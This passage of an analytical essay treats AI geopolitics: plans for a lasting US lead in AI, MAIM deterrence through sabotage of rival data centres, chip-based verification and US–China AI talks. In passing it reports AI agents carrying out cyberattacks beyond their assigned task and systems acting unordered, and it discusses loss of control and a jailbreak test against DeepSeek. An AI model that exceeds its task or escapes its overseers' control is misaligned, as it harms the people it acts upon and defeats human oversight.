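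Dafoe's agenda drew directly on the history of 1945–1949. It described four kinds of international body, from an agency that only sets safety standards to one that controls the dangerous materials itself, and named the last after the Atomic Development Authority of the Acheson–Lilienthal report. It also proposed studying why that report and the Baruch Plan had failed.

Dafoe treated the number of powers mainly as a choice about how to govern AI. He wrote that a "cooperating multipolar world" might be able to keep AI safe, but that safety might instead require concentrating power and authority. Like other writers on AI, he did not say whether "multipolar" meant two powers or ten.

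Dafoe's agenda has a separate part on domestic politics, which covers surveillance, inequality and public opinion. His example was *Sputnik*, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957. American intelligence knew about Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower's administration tried to persuade the public that the launch was unimportant. But within months public alarm had changed American technology policy. In the two-period example, this would look like one government reacting to its rival, although voters were pushing their own leaders into a race.

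### Horowitz on who can use AI

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that leads in AI would be large or lasting. His *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) covers narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as playing Go or recognising objects in drone video. He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, and thought its effect on military power would depend on how quickly it spread and how well armed forces could adapt to it.

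Zwetsloot and Dafoe both recommended Horowitz's article. Although its title mentions the balance of power, Horowitz made no argument about how many poles are safest. He cited Waltz's 1979 book when discussing how quickly states copy military technology, and wrote that later research had found copying much harder than Waltz suggested. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used its planes mainly to spot targets for battleships, because battleship admirals ran the service. The Americans and Japanese had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. The Soviet Union then tried for decades to operate carriers this way and failed. These cases weaken Waltz's claim that competition makes states adopt what works.

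Horowitz described two ways AI might spread. If military AI depends mostly on commercial technology, many countries can buy or copy it, and competition will resemble that over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. If the most important uses have no civilian equivalent, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, the United States, China and Russia will compete mainly with one another, and whichever adapts badly could fall behind.

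He expected security dilemmas whether AI spread slowly or quickly. If it spreads slowly, states fear falling behind for a long time, and if it spreads quickly, they have to race to keep up. They may also assume the worst because a rival's progress in software is much harder to measure than its progress in building an aircraft carrier, which is another example of Fearon's problem of hidden information.

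Horowitz mentioned general AI only briefly. He thought one country was unlikely to get far enough ahead to secure its lead before others caught up, which is close to Hanson's objection to Bostrom. His argument is strongest for technology that companies sell around the world, and weaker if a government takes over the leading project and keeps its results secret. If he is right, preventive war is also less likely, because armed forces that take years to absorb a new technology give their rivals time to adjust and negotiate.

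But governments act on what they expect, which may be quite different. Horowitz began his article with Vladimir Putin's September 2017 remark that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". A leader who takes this literally will put *p*₂ close to zero if a rival seems about to pull ahead, and may attack even if the rival's lead would last only a few months.

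## 2024–2026: plans for a lasting democratic lead in AI

Horowitz doubted that any country could get far enough ahead in AI to secure its lead. By 2024 some people who had worked on the leading systems disagreed and published plans for the United States and its allies to gain and keep such a lead. In these plans the poles were states again, and "bipolar" meant two powers, as in the Cold War.

### Aschenbrenner's precedents

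In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series on the future of AI. He thought it plausible that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher. Many copies of such an AI, working around the clock, might then make a decade of progress in a year or less and go on to develop superintelligence. He therefore wanted the largest data centres built in the United States or allied democracies, with much better protection against Chinese spies. He expected the American government to take over the work eventually, as it had run the Manhattan Project.

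Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive as the coalition's technical advantage over Iraq in 1991. Iraq is an easy case, partly for the reasons Biddle gave and partly because it had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner suggested that superintelligence might let its owner destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could use them. Gubrud had feared much the same of nanotechnology, and both capabilities are hypothetical.

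His other precedent was the control of nuclear weapons. He wanted the United States to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world while it was ahead, and called this "the only path that's been shown to work". In his account, other countries gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology, and American military power backed the bargain.

Nuclear history is a poor precedent for rules that a single leader imposes. The Baruch Plan failed while the United States still had its nuclear monopoly. By the time of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, five states had tested nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union had drafted much of the treaty together because neither wanted more nuclear powers. The treaty is a better precedent for a deal between two strong rivals.

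### Amodei's entente

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as a threat while offering a share in the benefits of AI to every country that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off giving up the competition. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a world where democracies keep the upper hand and Francis Fukuyama's hopes for the final triumph of liberal democracy come true.

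He compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. That programme helped many countries build research reactors, but India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. Sharing AI might be safer if other countries could use a model without having a copy of it. They would then depend on the coalition to keep the service running.

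This dependence is the main drawback for an adversary. Once China had stopped competing, it could not make the coalition keep sharing. The Baruch Plan had put Stalin in a similar position. Amodei wrote that success would require "extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick", but even a wise promise might not bind later governments.

The essay takes the strategy from a forthcoming RAND paper. Its acknowledgments list the political scientist Allan Dafoe among those who reviewed drafts, but its notes cite no work on polarity.

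### One pole or two in 2027

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that was close to the best American ones on some tasks, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell about 17 per cent. Many people concluded that American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the restrictions now mattered even more.

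He argued that when training becomes more efficient, AI companies spend the savings on training smarter models, so the best models need more and more chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive, most likely, in 2026 or 2027. American companies would certainly have the chips. The world would be bipolar if China had them too, and otherwise unipolar at least for a time. Because AI can help to build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He thought China might smuggle in tens of thousands of chips, but hardly millions.

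In Amodei's "unipolar" world, only the United States and its allies have the most powerful models. By the older definition, China would still be a pole without those models if it kept its nuclear forces and its industry, unless the models cancelled out both. Waltz thought that two superpowers would watch each other closely and match each other's efforts. Amodei, who did not mention Waltz, expected a bipolar world to tip towards China because it could direct more of its talent and money to military uses of AI and had a large industrial base. He did not explain why the United States would fail to respond as it had to Soviet missiles.

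### How long a lead in chips lasts

A little arithmetic shows how chips turn into a lead. Suppose the leader has *k* times as much computing power ("compute") as the follower, and the compute needed to reach any given level of capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. The follower can then match the leader's present model after

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g* years.

Amodei guessed that *g* was about 4. The table also gives the result if AI doubled the pace of these improvements, which would raise *g* to 16. Both columns assume that the follower learns every improvement as soon as the leader does and gets no more chips.

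| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if *g* = 4 | Lag if *g* = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 3 months |
| 3 times | 10 months | 5 months |
| 11 times | 21 months | 10 months |
| 25 times | 28 months | 14 months |

The first two rows roughly match his account of DeepSeek. He guessed that the major American companies had two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and he judged an earlier DeepSeek model close to American models seven to ten months older. This is only one case, and it rests on unconfirmed reports about DeepSeek's chips.

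In this model, a constant advantage in chips keeps the lag the same from year to year. Faster progress shortens the lag if both sides share the improvements. The lead grows only if the leader finds improvements that the follower cannot get. If efficiency rose sixfold a year for the leader and fourfold for the follower, an 11-fold chip advantage would be equivalent to a 37-fold one after three years, and the lag would grow from 21 months to 31. The follower would still reach everything the leader had reached, but later, so a lasting order needs something more, such as a leader willing to use its lead to stop the follower.

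Anthropic itself later argued for a growing lead. Its *2028*, published in May 2026, cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its controls, it could have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. More compute lets a company run more experiments and find better algorithms, and AI increasingly helps with this research. Anthropic hoped that American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, with the lead still growing. Customers and allies would then gather around American AI and strengthen the coalition.

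| Plan | Source of the lead | How the lead grows | How it becomes a lasting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Data centres in democracies, better secrecy | AI automates AI research | Military superiority lets Washington set the rules |
| Amodei, 2024 | Secure supply chain, rivals denied chips | Rapid scaling and a growing coalition | Rivals accept benefits in place of competition |
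| Amodei, 2025 | China cannot get millions of chips | AI helps to build better AI | The temporary lead might become durable |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Tighter controls on chips and on copying models | More compute yields better algorithms | Partners adopt American AI and its rules |

The existing gap in chips had not yet produced a lead of this size. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By the formula above, a country with only that share of the compute would be more than two years behind, but in May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". It attributed the smaller lead to smuggling, to Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. American prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two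 others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. China also has chips it bought legally in earlier years. But the small lead could also mean that compute matters less than Anthropic believes, and only stricter enforcement would show which explanation is right. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer because it competes with the companies it wants to restrict.

### What critics expect a rival to do

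Critics trained in international relations were struck by how casually these plans treated unipolarity, since scholars had argued for decades about whether it was stable. They expected other states to balance against a bid for dominance, and to do so more strongly the larger the bid. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, a concept McIntosh had applied to AI in 2010.

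In Fearon's and Powell's models, a state has the most reason to fight when it expects a large, rapid and permanent loss of power, and a plan for an "eternal 1991" would give Beijing reason to expect such a loss. Companies in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, and chip controls may also mean that China would lose less if a war over the island stopped production.

Another objection is that even a very large lead in AI may not let the United States run the world. At the height of its power after 1991, it left Somalia after a battle that killed 18 of its soldiers, and it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. It later fought for twenty years in Afghanistan, whose economy is less than a thousandth the size of its own, and the Taliban returned to power. The United States used only part of its strength in these conflicts because they did not matter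 enough to it to use more. A lead in AI would not by itself change how much Americans are willing to sacrifice. And if allies grew uneasy about American dominance, military threats might become Washington's main way of enforcing rules on AI.

The lead might also fail to prevent the harm it is meant to prevent. If capability rises smoothly, a country two years behind could still have AI good enough to watch and censor its whole population. The leader could stop this only if it crossed some threshold first and then kept everyone else from crossing it.

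Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, objected to the plan on different grounds. In *The AGI entente delusion*, he called it fundamentally flawed and against American interests, whatever one's ethics or view of geopolitics. He doubted that anyone could control the winning AI. Bauschard similarly argues that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh armies, factories and alliances, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it.

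### The case for a lead

The best answer to these critics is that democracies need a lead in AI mainly to prevent a Chinese lead from entrenching dictatorship, and that they can do this without ever dominating China. As Anthropic points out, dictators used to need large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people could refuse. AI could do much of this work without them. A regime that no longer depended on obedient police might be very hard to remove, and if it also led in military AI, foreign countries could not remove it either.

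A lead may also make AI development safer. Anthropic expects companies and governments to cut corners on safety when the race is close, as the racing model of 2013 predicts. It also cites evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

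The prediction that states will balance against a dominant power has a mixed record, too. No coalition formed against the United States after 1991. The countries best placed to join one now include Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, which would belong to Amodei's entente. Their companies make essential parts of the chip supply chain, which gives the democracies a hold over AI that the United States never had over the bomb, since Soviet scientists could find uranium and work out how to build one. China is building up its own chip industry, but it began years before the controls.

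These are good reasons to prefer a moderate American lead to a Chinese one or a very close race, but they give much less support to the claim that the lead could produce a lasting world order. The difficulties in Somalia and Afghanistan might disappear if AI made it easy to police a foreign country, but such policing would be the automated repression Anthropic fears from Beijing. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* finds the same tension in an essay Amodei published in June 2026, where the state is both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of tyranny.

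### Eight futures instead of two

Anthropic's scenarios differ only in how far behind China is. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead sorts possible futures by how powerful AI becomes, how easy it is to copy, and whether China is really racing for the most advanced systems. If each question has two possible answers, there are eight futures.

The plans for a lasting lead best fit one of the eight futures, in which AI is extremely powerful and hard to copy and China is racing. If AI is powerful but easy to copy, chip controls gain little time, and defences against misuse matter more. If its power is limited, the country that puts AI to work fastest may gain more than the one with the best model. And if China is mainly trying to apply AI cheaply in its factories and services, an American crash programme might start a race that wasn't already under way. A government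 doesn't know which of these futures it is in, so it has reason to prefer measures that help in several of them, such as better security at AI companies.

Other writers still divide the future into one dominant AI or many, as *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* does. This division leaves out China's intentions, but it raises the possibility that the United States could win the contest with China and still contain several powerful AI systems that nobody fully controls. The eight futures omit this possibility because they treat AI as something that states have and use.

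### Spending the lead

Amodei had changed his advice by September 2026 because of this possibility. In January he had published an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a warning that governments, companies and the public were vastly underestimating the risks. But he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going.

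Eight months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because AI agents at OpenAI had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not want to halt training, and he still supported keeping advanced chips from China.

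The earlier plans aimed to extend the lead. Later plans also involved using it to slow down for safety work. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and works at half speed while the follower continues at full speed. The follower catches up after a year, in which the leader makes six months of progress and so gains six months for safety work. At quarter speed, the follower catches up after eight months, in which the leader makes two months of progress, and the gain is again six months. Whatever speed it chooses, the leader can't delay its progress by more than its lead without falling behind, unless the follower slows down too. Chinese companies that rely on distillation might slow down unintentionally, because they would have less to copy.

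Amodei thought that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. That is about as long as the whole lead Anthropic hoped to have by 2028, and longer than the lead of several months it claimed in May. Gaining that time would therefore require either much stricter chip controls or China's cooperation, and the controls make that cooperation harder to get.

The first reactions were discouraging. The heads of several rival AI companies supported Amodei, but President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

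In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci objects that Amodei cannot expect China to negotiate while he calls it a grave danger. Falcucci suggests starting from what both sides stand to lose. His model is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, which Amodei had mentioned himself. But those talks produced their first agreements in 1972, when Soviet nuclear forces had roughly caught up with American ones. Amodei wants China to accept limits while it is still behind and cannot buy the best chips, which is much closer to what Baruch asked of Moscow in 1946.

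## 2025–2026: deterrence between states racing for superintelligence

Under the plans for a lasting democratic lead, China could accept the coalition's terms or keep racing from behind. A lagging state can also try to wreck the leader's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any state close to sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to try this, and that the expectation could deter all states from seeking such control. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

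### How the threat should work

If only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it might invent weapons fast enough to disarm its nuclear rivals, and those rivals could not trust a promise that it would hold back. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, quotes Amodei's remark that a temporary lead in AI could become a durable one. Amodei wrote that to win support for chip controls, but a Russian or Chinese planner could read it as a reason for sabotage.

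Sabotage would also cost much less than the preventive wars in Powell's models. The most advanced AI needs data centres worth billions of dollars, which are too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Rivals would start with spying, then move to covert interference and open attacks, and physically strike data centres only as a last resort. At each step, the target would have warning that worse could follow.

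Hendrycks and colleagues think states would be tempted to sabotage one another's AI projects anyway, so they want to make this more predictable. Governments would say in advance what would provoke them, keep discussing where the limits lie and let one another inspect data centres. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that others took it for a bid for dominance. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's retaliation. But a project that a foreign intelligence service can enter may also be open to criminals, and the strategy is also meant to keep dangerous AI out of their hands.

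The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* notes that Yudkowsky had already proposed in 2023 that countries sign a moratorium on the most advanced AI and be willing to bomb a rogue data centre outside it. Under MAIM, the threat could come before the agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues call their approach a "Multipolar Strategy", meaning one that leaves no state with a monopoly, and it could work between two powers or among five.

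### Prevention instead of punishment

The name invites a comparison with nuclear deterrence, but the two threats work quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat is | Destroying the attacker's cities | Disabling the rival's AI project |
| What triggers it | A nuclear attack | Signs that a rival is nearing sole control of superintelligence |
| Whether others can see the trigger | Explosions are unmistakable, though warning systems give false alarms | Only partly, because the decisive steps happen in software |
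| Whether the target can hit back | Yes, if it still has nuclear forces, though this would not save its cities | Yes, with its armed forces or with sabotage of its own |
| How long the threat stays credible | As long as enough forces can survive a first strike | Until the project is too well protected to stop, or has succeeded |

In one respect, MAIM's threat is more credible than the threats of retaliation that Schelling tried to make convincing, because a state benefits immediately from disabling a rival project that may soon overpower it.

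The weakness is that the target loses so little. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues objected that giving up an AI project costs a state about as much as having a rival destroy it, so the state may as well try. Suppose that sole control of superintelligence is worth 100 units to a state, that trying for it costs 5, and that rivals stop the attempt with probability *s*. Trying is then worth

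100(1 − *s*) − 5,

which is positive unless *s* is above 95 per cent. If the rivals could also inflict 900 units of damage, as a nuclear power could, trying would be worth 95 − 1,000*s*, and a 10 per cent chance of the threat being carried out would be enough to deter. A threat of punishment can work even when it is doubtful, but a threat that only prevents has to be nearly certain to succeed.

The number of powers matters again here. If one rival has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project, the state in this example still goes ahead. Two such rivals acting independently have a 96 per cent chance between them, just enough to deter it. But each additional rival might also attack by mistake. If each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk is about 4 per cent with two rivals and almost 10 per cent with five. Rivals may also leave the dangerous work of stopping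 the project to one another, as Waltz feared states would do when facing an aggressor.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state determined to go ahead would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow it down. It might also choose safer methods if rivals reserved their strongest threats for the riskiest ones. If it ignored every warning, others would know its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". This is a reasonable argument that MAIM would cause delay, but the argument for deterrence depends on those next steps. They would presumably go beyond the AI project, so MAIM would rely on punishment after all.

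They also describe MAIM as preemption, which usually means striking an enemy who is about to attack. But a state training a powerful AI may not plan to attack anyone. Its rivals would strike because they expected it to become much stronger, which is the reasoning behind preventive war.

### Seeing the trigger

Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM requires a government to know a lot about its enemy's laboratories. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine funded by Hendrycks's own centre, argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

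False alarms could be common even with good spies. Suppose an agency watches 100 large AI projects, two of which are dangerous, and it flags 90 per cent of dangerous projects and 5 per cent of harmless ones. On average it will flag 1.8 dangerous projects and 4.9 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms will be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their inspection proposals would reduce the problem. They are right that governments would be afraid either way. But a government that plans to act on its fears needs better information than one that plans to wait, and inspection helps only after rivals agree to it.

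The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* describes a December 2026 forum in Hong Kong where Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that a company building one of the best models might not foresee the moment when it goes beyond its limits. A foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to predict that moment any better.

### Where the red line lies

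The clearest red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. David Abecassis, another critic, argued that this could lead to superintelligence in days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could use inspections to enforce earlier red lines if this one proved too late. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two were probably only months apart. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford also rejects the parallel with nuclear deterrence, partly because a saboteur may be hard to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of months could become enormous once AI does the research. If progress followed Bostrom's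 equation, though, the race would look close until its last few weeks, and rivals would see little reason to act until it was almost too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on American infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to test how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas companies hand research over to AI gradually. The panellists in Hong Kong agreed that the industry was already dealing with AI systems that build their successors with little human involvement. A government enforcing this red line would have to decide how much human involvement is enough, and its rival might disagree in good faith.

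Hendrycks and Khoja write that if verbal warnings fail, states can use early acts of sabotage to signal that the target has crossed a line. Yet in answering Wildeford and Delaney, they say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who did the damage. Both claims cannot be true of the same attack, because engineers who blame a failed training run on a software fault have received no message, and those who suspect sabotage but don't know its source cannot tell whose limits they have crossed.

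### Spreading the work out

The claim that AI projects are easy to sabotage rests largely on the size of their data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss a state that divides the work among many ordinary data centres. If a project used ten sites, an attacker with an independent 90 per cent chance of disabling each would have only about a 35 per cent chance of disabling them all (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

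Training one very large model across distant sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. But thousands of copies of a finished model can work on separate research problems in separate places, and the model can be copied to a backup site. Dispersal would therefore protect an intelligence recursion, the activity most important for MAIM to stop, better than it would protect the training that came before. An attacker would still slow the work by destroying some sites, and could also cut off the supply of new chips.

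### How sabotage might escalate

Rehman and colleagues warned that a state might attack too early on poor intelligence, and called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a bid for total dominance is the real coercion and that sabotaging it is self-defence. Each government would probably see its own project as defensive and its rival's as a bid for dominance, so they could not use this principle to decide who should stop.

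They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. That campaign began with sabotage. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Iran soon replaced them, and in 2025 the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The United States and China can destroy each other's cities, whereas Iran could not threaten American ones.

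The danger extends beyond the two leaders. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They argue that these risks come from the race itself, which is largely true. But they also want international norms to become "more accepting" of sabotage, which would make it easier for a government to justify an attack based on a mistake.

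### Would superintelligence end nuclear deterrence?

The argument assumes that sole control of superintelligence could threaten a nuclear-armed state's survival. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers that disagree about this and much else. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published it in September 2025, and Horowitz was one of the editors. The papers concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people.

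Fearon argues that AGI would give no state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. The defender can use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, keep critical systems off computer networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. The attacker could never rehearse the attack under real conditions. If AI gave it a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each of 600 warheads, there would still be about a 45 per cent chance that at least one survived (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45), and the attacker could not be sure that the true figure was 99.9 per cent rather than 99. Fearon worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups to make weapons of mass destruction or turn societies against themselves.

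If Fearon is right, a country behind in AI can protect itself by making its nuclear forces harder to destroy, and has much less reason to attack data centres. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) similarly treats MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI. Fearon's case is strong for large, varied arsenals but weaker for small ones. It is also weaker for pressure short of invasion, since a state with an enormous economic lead might get its way without attacking.

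But Karl Mueller's paper points out that governments act on what they believe. Even if a disarming strike is unrealistic, a government could attack preventively because it fears that a rival will soon be capable of one. Mueller asks how a state could avert attacks on its AI projects, which are the attacks MAIM relies on. The state could protect the projects, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals, for instance by sharing technology. Threats of retaliation are least useful against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

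Of Mueller's options, protection conflicts most directly with MAIM. Strong defences could deter an attack by making it likely to fail. But they take time to build, and a rival that sees them going up may strike while it still can. Hardening a project is therefore more dangerous the closer that project seems to superintelligence.

Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and thinks the rush is already leading companies to neglect safety and security. Brundage has the better case on speed, because Kreps's argument also depends on openness, and competitors in a hurry have strong reasons to hide what they are doing.

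### Checks built into the chips

Most of these problems would be smaller if states could verify what their rivals were doing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control would struggle because military and civilian AI often use the same software and hardware, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from large markets. The cartel could calm fears about particular weapons, but it would do little about an intelligence recursion, which would probably begin inside a civilian company.

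Another 2025 proposal, by James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues, would build the assurance into the chips. Under their "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", each AI chip would sit beside a secure processor, in a casing designed to resist tampering, and the processor would monitor how the owner used the chip. Two states could agree on a rule, such as a maximum size for training runs. The processor could either supply evidence that the owner was obeying the rule or block work that broke it. Neither side would have to reveal its models. Automatic enforcement would also make the rule harder to abandon than a promise, which would ease the commitment problem that defeated the Baruch Plan.

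Such a scheme would not cover the millions of ordinary chips already in use. Each state would also have to trust the design of chips made in the other country or help check them. And somebody would have to hold the cryptographic keys needed to change the rules. A single body with that power over every advanced chip would be partway to being a singleton, so the rivals would probably insist that any change require the consent of both.

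### A dialogue about accidents

Washington and Beijing have so far taken far more modest steps. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry described it as part of the two countries' trade talks (华尔街见闻, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). The two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

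Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that their summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports.

The nearest Cold War precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised event that might set off a nuclear weapon. An AI version could be valuable even if neither side gave up anything in the race. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese networks on their own, a quick explanation from Washington might keep Beijing from treating it as sabotage. But Beijing would have to believe the explanation, and a government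 that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. A notification system also would not settle who may build superintelligence, or how fast.

In November Bessent said that the dialogue would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. By early December, The Free Press Journal described the status of both the dialogue and the notification system as unclear. Citing the *South China Morning Post*, it added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November.

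Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement may still be useful as a shared norm, but it would not rule out most of the sabotage that MAIM envisages, since a human can order a cyberattack on a data centre.

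The competition continued alongside these talks. On 16 November the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. At the Hong Kong forum Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, rejected American calls for a slowdown, saying that "development is paramount". But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. By then Amodei was asking for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself, and Wang, who had become Meta's chief AI officer, was warning publicly that people could lose control of superintelligence. Gong Ke, another Chinese speaker at the forum, suggested a smaller first step, in which the two governments would agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report to each other.

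## Which Cold War assumptions AI strategists kept

Washington and Beijing are negotiating about AI systems that neither government built. Private companies design the leading American models and decide how to test them, and the systems sometimes do things that nobody at the company ordered. Most AI strategists still write about what "the United States" or "China" will do, as Cold War theorists did. Allison criticised this habit in 1969, when he described a government as a collection of organisations and rival officials. AI writing often treats both the state and the AI project inside it as single rational actors. The racing model of 2013 described each project only by its capability and its level of safety.

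### States that do not own their AI

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) "assume (but do not argue for)" the view that states are rational, well-informed actors that put their own survival first. This is defensible because they are arguing from their opponents' premises. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence believe that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that other governments know this. Katzke and Futerman reply that a Chinese government that knew this would have strong reasons to attack the American project before it was finished. A reader who doubts that states are so rational can reject this reply, but must then also give up much of the case for racing.

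The doubt is reasonable. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior people in national security for *AI and International Security*. One of them, the retired American general Jack Shanahan, said decision-makers were torn between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it could not add four-digit numbers.

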